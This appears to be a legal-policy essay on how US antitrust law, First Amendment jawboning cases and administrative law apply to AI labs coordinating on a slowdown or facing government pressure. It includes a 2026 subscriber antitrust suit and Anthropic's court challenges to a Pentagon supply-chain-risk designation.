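Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these outright, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A violation can lead to criminal prosecution or civil suits, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

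The leading case on official encouragement also involves oil. In the mid-1930s, large American oil companies bought up surplus gasoline from small refiners to keep prices from falling. They had worked on a similar plan with federal officials under a New Deal statute, but the Supreme Court struck down the main part of that statute in 1935 and the companies carried on. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court upheld their convictions. It held that the companies had no immunity even if officials had known of the purchases and tacitly approved them. Congress had provided a formal way to get approval, and the companies had not used it.

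Later administrations took this risk seriously. From 1969, Japanese and European steelmakers limited their exports to the United States after talks with the State Department. An American consumer group sued, and in 1973 a federal judge declared that the president could not exempt the arrangement from antitrust law. An appeals court set the declaration aside because the group had dropped its antitrust claims, but Congress still passed a statute in 1974 to protect the steelmakers.

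When Japan agreed to limit car exports in 1981, the Japanese and US governments tried to avoid antitrust problems. MITI gave each car maker a written directive with its own maximum, so that the companies did not have to agree on limits among themselves. The US attorney general wrote to the Japanese ambassador that American courts should regard such limits as compelled by the Japanese government. An order from MITI therefore gave the car makers more legal protection than a request would have.

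Safety is not a general excuse for restricting competition either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful, because Congress had already decided to favour it.

A case from 1969 is closer to an AI slowdown. The Justice Department accused American car makers of agreeing to delay developing and installing pollution controls. The companies settled without a trial, so no court ruled on the facts, but the government had treated an agreement to slow innovation as a possible antitrust violation. A judge applying the rule of reason might find it important that labs would be delaying a product they consider dangerous, while the car makers allegedly delayed a safeguard.

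Labs face much less legal risk when they work together on other matters. Antitrust law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation. Sharing information about software flaws or common test methods is also easier to defend than agreeing when to train the next model, because it need not limit what any lab sells. The signatories of the September 2026 joint accord promised to meet regularly, and their legal risk is lowest if they confine those meetings to such subjects.

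### Ways to get protection in advance

A company that wants reassurance can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. In the letter, the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. It publishes the letter and usually the request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, can issue similar advisory opinions.

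A favourable letter greatly reduces the danger of prosecution, provided the company has described its plan fully and honestly. But the department can still bring a civil suit later, and the letter does not bind state governments or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented subscribers from suing the labs, although it might have helped the labs' defence.

The agencies could also explain their position to the whole industry. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted in July that the agencies were updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. In comments on the update, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. These would help firms share information, but a safe harbour wide enough to cover a joint slowdown would be much more controversial.

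The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Section 708 lets the government bring companies together to make a "voluntary agreement" when conditions may directly threaten national defence. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Officials run the meetings and keep a record, and the antitrust agencies monitor what the companies do. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

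A company that follows the procedure has a defence against both government and private antitrust suits. The defence covers only what the company does to develop or carry out the approved agreement. The company has to prove that it qualifies, and it loses the defence if it acted in order to violate antitrust law. In the oil companies' case, the defence might have covered a price ceiling that officials had approved, but not a private agreement to charge the maximum.

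Section 708 only permits companies to cooperate, so it doesn't matter here that the president lacks the power to force labs into testing under the Act. The difficulty is political, because officials would have to find that fast AI progress might threaten national defence when the president has said that the United States must win the AI race. They could more easily find a threat to national defence when approving an agreement to share warnings about dangerous models.

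### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the development of competing products, and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and have asked for triple damages and an order stopping the alleged agreement.

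The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests almost entirely on public statements. According to the complaint, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed a few days later that the three labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) had begun working together some weeks earlier.

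The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They accept that each company may slow down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026), but object to what they call a "shortcut" of collective restraint. They also don't mind the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

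The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. An executive can support slower progress in principle without promising to delay anything, and the complaint contains no internal documents showing what each company would do or for how long. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more than the favourable replies to the essay do, because it shows the companies were already talking. But the companies may have been discussing safety standards, which would be much easier to defend than a timetable for new models.

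They may also struggle to prove their losses, as the Japanese kerosene buyers did. A court would have to estimate how good ChatGPT or Claude would have become without the alleged agreement, and how much more a subscription would then have been worth. That is harder than estimating the price of kerosene. An order to stop the agreement would not require this estimate, so it may be the more realistic threat to the labs.

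The court does not appear to have ruled on these claims as of early December 2026. The suit may already have discouraged cooperation, though, because company lawyers now know that plaintiffs will use an executive's public support for a slowdown as evidence.

### The argument over a waiver

Amodei had foreseen the problem in his essay. He wrote that the government could help by mediating talks between labs "or at least" enabling them. To enable the talks, officials would not have to take part, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

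Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

This is a harsh reading of Altman's remark, because much safety work needs no exemption. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The two executives may also have had different activities in mind. Altman is probably right about comparing safety tests, and Amodei is right to worry about agreeing on the pace of development.

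Amodei's proposal has a legal weakness, however, because no agency can waive private claims under the Sherman Act outside special procedures such as section 708. Congress would have to pass an exemption. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had already tried to attach one to defence legislation.

The antitrust agencies seem unlikely to help. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, a much wider request than Amodei's waiver for conversations. The administration's phrase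 "moat-digging" implies that the leading labs want to keep smaller competitors from catching up.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement among the leading companies could preserve their market shares, much as the steel quotas of 1965 favoured the largest producers. But an agreement can serve the companies' interests and still reduce a real danger. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust suits may deter clearly beneficial cooperation.

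The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts and published their answers in November as *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One thought business review letters would suit the problem well but lacked confidence in the present agencies. Another asked for prompt replies to requests for these letters, which matters in AI because a slow answer could arrive after the model in question has been released.

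The experts disagreed more about how to treat safety. One believed the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case and objected to any test that would let agencies trade competition against safety, arguing that agencies have no expertise in doing so. A third preferred regulation before release, saying the labs had shown that their incentives would not keep AI safe. The Chamber quoted its experts anonymously and did not say how many held each view, so their answers are better evidence of the arguments than of what antitrust lawyers generally think.

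Regulation would avoid much of the problem. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. If a statute required every lab to slow down, none would need a promise from its rivals.

### One delay, requested in two ways

Suppose an official asks three labs to postpone training their next models by six weeks. A lab that delays alone loses 50, because customers move to its rivals. If the other two also delay, it loses only 10. The official can offer goodwill worth 20 but makes no threat, so under the earlier inequality a lab complies only if it expects to lose less than 20.

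In the first version, the official calls each lab separately and doesn't tell it how the others replied. Each lab thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that both rivals will delay and a 50 per cent chance that neither will. Its expected loss from complying is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30, so it refuses. It would comply only if it thought the chance that both would delay was above 75 per cent. If all three complied, the legal risk would be low, because American courts do not infer an agreement merely because competitors act in the same way.

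In the second version, the labs meet and promise each other to wait. Each now expects to lose about 10 and gladly complies. The labs wait the six weeks, but subscribers could challenge their agreement. If the official had suggested or attended the meeting, that would not help the labs much unless the government had followed the procedure in section 708.

Japanese law might be more lenient toward the meeting, but only if the labs did no more than follow a lawful request. If the official asked for a delay of up to six weeks, and the labs agreed to all take the full six weeks and restart on the same day, they would be making the same mistake as the oil companies.

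It would also be risky for the official to seek the benefits of both versions by telling each lab that the other two had agreed. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in letters that named all eight. The Supreme Court inferred that the distributors had agreed with each other, partly because each would have lost business by accepting alone. A lab that accepts a delay only after hearing that its rivals have agreed could face the same argument.

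The official could instead threaten each lab separately. If a lab expected to lose 40 from retaliation and 20 in goodwill by refusing, it would rather delay alone and lose 50. It would then have its own reason to comply, so a court would be less likely to infer an agreement with rivals. But the lab might have grounds to sue the official.

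## Challenging informal pressure in American courts

American officials may urge a company to do almost anything. This common practice, known as "jawboning", becomes unlawful mainly when they add a threat. The Supreme Court has distinguished persuasion from coercion in cases about books, gun advocacy and social media. None of these cases involved a dangerous product, so they are only partly useful to a lab that officials are pressing to test or delay a model.

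### Three cases on persuasion and coercion

In 1956 Rhode Island's legislature created a commission to protect young people from indecent publications. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone. It sent lists of titles it considered objectionable to a wholesale distributor, thanked him in advance for his cooperation, and reminded him that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done in response. The distributor stopped taking orders for the listed titles and returned unsold copies to the publishers.

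Four publishers sued, and in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship. The commission had no formal power, but the Court reasoned that people rarely ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The publishers could sue even though the commission had written only to their distributor.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned the National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun rights. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, met executives from the insurance market Lloyd's. According to the NRA, she told them she would be less interested in pursuing Lloyd's for breaches of insurance law if it stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's cut its ties with the NRA.

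The Court unanimously allowed the NRA's suit to proceed. Vullo could criticize the NRA and enforce insurance law, but she could not threaten enforcement to punish the group's advocacy. To decide whether a message is coercive, courts consider its wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took it as a threat, and whether it mentioned bad consequences. The NRA still had to prove its allegations. In 2025 an appeals court ended the claim against Vullo because the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make her personally liable.

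In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms such as Facebook to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Six justices held that none of the plaintiffs had standing, the right to bring the case. Each plaintiff had to connect a particular official's pressure to a restriction on particular speech, and to show that such a restriction was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had started doing so before many of their contacts with officials. The Court therefore never decided whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

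### Why a threat is not enough

A plaintiff who complains about what a company did under pressure must prove both that an official made a threat and that the threat caused the company's decision. The inequality from the Japanese disputes, C < p × R + G, shows why these are separate requirements. An official's words may show that the company had reason to fear retaliation, so p × R was above zero. But the threat changed the decision only if the company would otherwise have refused, which means the cost of complying, C, was greater than the value of goodwill, G.

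Suppose an official threatens two labs with retaliation unless they delay their models. Each expects to lose 30 from retaliation and 15 in goodwill if it refuses. The first lab would lose 40 by delaying, so it complies only because of the threat. The second would lose 10 by delaying, which is less than the lost goodwill alone, so it would have complied anyway. Only the first lab's customers could trace their loss to the official.

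The company holds most of the evidence about harm from informal pressure. A customer who sued over the short delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026 would struggle to prove that government pressure caused it, because OpenAI had several reasons of its own to agree to the delay. Its internal emails might show which reason mattered, but a lab that wants to stay on good terms with officials is unlikely to volunteer them.

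### Whether releasing a model is speech

*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect people whose views officials want to suppress. An official who asks to test a model's hacking skills usually wants to know what the model can do. The cases therefore help a lab only if releasing a model counts as speech, or if the official is really punishing the lab for something it said.

One of the best precedents for treating a model's release as speech comes from export control. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program online. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that programmers use source code to express ideas and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion over publication. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling is not binding. Labs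 could also argue that they choose what a model will discuss or refuse, somewhat as an editor does, and that users have a right to receive information.

Bernstein is a weaker precedent for a model than for a program. Programmers can read source code to learn how an encryption method works, but nobody reads a model's billions of weights that way. With a closed model, the lab sells only access to a service, and no person decides what each answer will say. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

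Even if releasing a model counts as speech, the government can restrict what software does more easily than the ideas it expresses. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. A court would probably treat a short delay to test a model's hacking skills in a similar way. It should be much more suspicious of officials who delay a model because they dislike its political answers.

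### Administrative law and the export control exemption

A lab can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 without showing that anyone wanted to suppress speech. The Act lets courts set aside an agency's action if it exceeds the agency's legal authority, ignores a required procedure or has no reasoned basis. But the action must be final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and legal consequences follow. This requirement resembles the Japanese rule that only a disposition can be revoked.

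The is-informed letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 would easily count as final, since it took effect at once and threatened penalties. Anthropic would also have had a strong argument that the Commerce Department lacked authority, because it is doubtful whether remote access is an export. However, the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's work under it from the 1946 Act's provisions on judicial review. A lab therefore can't bring the ordinary claim, even if the letter's legal basis is weak.

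The lab could still bring two narrower claims. First, courts are reluctant to read a statute as blocking constitutional claims, so the lab could argue that officials denied it a fair hearing or retaliated against its speech. Just Security reported that some observers already suspected a link between the June order and Anthropic's earlier dispute with the military, but the lab would need evidence of officials' motives. Second, it could argue that the department acted entirely outside its powers. The Supreme Court has kept that claim very narrow, and a plausible disagreement about what "export" means might not be enough.

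The lab could also disobey the letter and challenge its legality when the government tried to impose a penalty. But a wilful violation of export control law carries up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would take the risk.

An unwritten request is even harder to challenge. If an official calls a lab and asks it to limit a release, the lab has no new legal duty, and the government can deny that its permission was necessary. The president is not an "agency" under the 1946 Act, and the government might argue that a White House office isn't one either. A judge would also have few documents to examine. Even if the president has no power to require testing, as Ball and Frazier argued, a lab could not use that argument against a request, because officials don't need that power to ask.

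### The Pentagon's demand and the designation

The best test of these rules so far is a dispute in which the government wanted a lab to remove restrictions. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for either, and offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

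On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, a ban that on its face covered work unrelated to defence.

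The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, he emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

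More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

### Two courts and two answers

The department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and challenges under one of them go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in a federal trial court in San Francisco.

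Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. The D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that they also thought the company had raised "substantial challenges" and agreed to hear the case quickly.

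On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She treated the company's public explanation of its limits as protected speech, and cited *Vullo* to reject the argument that a dispute over business terms could not involve speech. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures, the government had to prove that it would have taken them anyway, not just that it could have.

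The government failed to do this. It had granted Anthropic high security clearances while the restrictions were in force, and its records contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Hegseth had also threatened to treat the company as essential to national security, which made little sense if he believed it might sabotage its own product. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

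Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. The company could have explained that it had no way to access or change Claude once the military had installed it. By the time of her ruling, the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could do so.

Hegseth's ban on contractors shows when an informal statement can count as final agency action. Lin held that she could review the ban even though he had announced it in a social media post, because he had stated a firm decision, effective immediately, and could enforce it by quietly refusing contracts to companies that disobeyed. She also found that eight other agencies had responded to Trump's post with final orders to stop using Anthropic's products. The Commerce Department, NASA and three others had taken steps to comply, but she found too little evidence that they had reached a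 final decision. A challenge to a private request that leaves the details open would probably fail for the same reason.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in Lin's case refers to an "adversary" who may "sabotage" or "subvert" a system. The statute before the D.C. Circuit also covers "manipulating" a system, which the majority held requires no bad motive. In its view, the law concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, adds that the judges gave the department "more deference" because the case involved national security.

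Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the statute for deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable.

The courts also disagreed about retaliation, which the difference in statutes doesn't explain. The D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the designation resulted from the company's refusal of contract terms, not from its speech. If other courts accept this distinction, a lab that quietly refuses a government request may have less protection than one punished for criticizing officials. Japan's rule against punishing refusal doesn't make this distinction.

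Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was apparently still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably hear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The D.C. Circuit's decision for now lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling rejects the wider bans.

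Courts are therefore willing to examine retaliation even when officials invoke national security, but they disagree about how closely to look. Lin also had unusually good evidence, because the president and Hegseth had insulted the company in the same posts that announced its punishment. *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) criticizes officials for making flimsy security allegations and attacking companies on social media. A more careful official could act from the same motive and leave much less evidence of it.

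### Who can sue when the lab complies

A lab that gives in to pressure has little reason to sue, even if its decision harms others. Its customers could argue that they resemble the publishers in *Bantam Books*, who lost sales because their distributor obeyed a state commission. But the commission meant to stop the sale of those publishers' books, while customers who wait two weeks for a model are a less direct target of the official's pressure. Under *Murthy*, they would also have to show that the lab would have released the model sooner without that pressure.

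Developers also have little time to get a ruling. Lin's first ruling came 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court, but OpenAI's restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days and the export order against Anthropic lasted 18. Once a model is available again, a court may dismiss a request to restore access because there is nothing left to order. Suing for damages would not solve this problem, because courts rarely award damages against federal officials. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court held that people cannot claim damages from federal officers for retaliation against speech unless Congress allows it. A separate statute permits such claims against state officials, such as Vullo.

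Rivals usually gain when another lab delays a model, so they seldom have a loss to sue over. A smaller lab might have a better case if officials invited only its larger competitors to join a testing programme and then favoured them when awarding contracts. It would have to show that it lost a real opportunity and that the preference broke a law other than the June executive order, which nobody can enforce in court.

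Foreign users have the weakest legal position. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A lab's foreign employees in the United States have a stronger one because the Constitution protects them, and they could have claimed a direct injury from the June export order.

None of these plaintiffs could easily sue the lab instead, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. Customers can bring an antitrust claim if labs agree to delay, but such a claim would not address pressure on a single lab.

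### Whether review would slow the response to danger

Officials can reply that judges are poorly placed to decide whether to stop a dangerous model. The evidence may be secret, and a model could help criminals attack hospitals before the court has read the filings. Wrongly allowing a release is also worse than wrongly delaying one, because a lab can recover from a two-week delay but nobody can undo a serious attack.

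This is a good argument for letting officials act first, but a weaker one for preventing courts from reviewing the action afterwards. Courts already allow urgent action before a hearing. For example, the government may freeze a suspected terrorist group's assets without warning because the group could move the money. Judges can also leave a measure in force while they review it, as the D.C. Circuit did in April. Lin's March order did not require the military to use Claude and left the department free to change suppliers lawfully.

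Review might also improve the government's decisions. If officials had shown Anthropic the memorandum before making the designation, the company could have corrected a basic mistake about how its product works. Writing down the danger, the legal authority and the restriction's end date would take an official perhaps a few hours. When even that is too long, letting the official do it within a few days after the order would work almost as well. A judge could review secret evidence in private.

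If courts review written orders strictly but can't review requests made by telephone, officials will have another reason to telephone. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring officials to record any request to delay a model and to confirm it in writing if the lab asks, as Japanese officials must normally do with oral guidance. It could also forbid retaliation against labs that refuse. Under these rules, officials could still ask for help within minutes, and most labs would probably give it in a real emergency.
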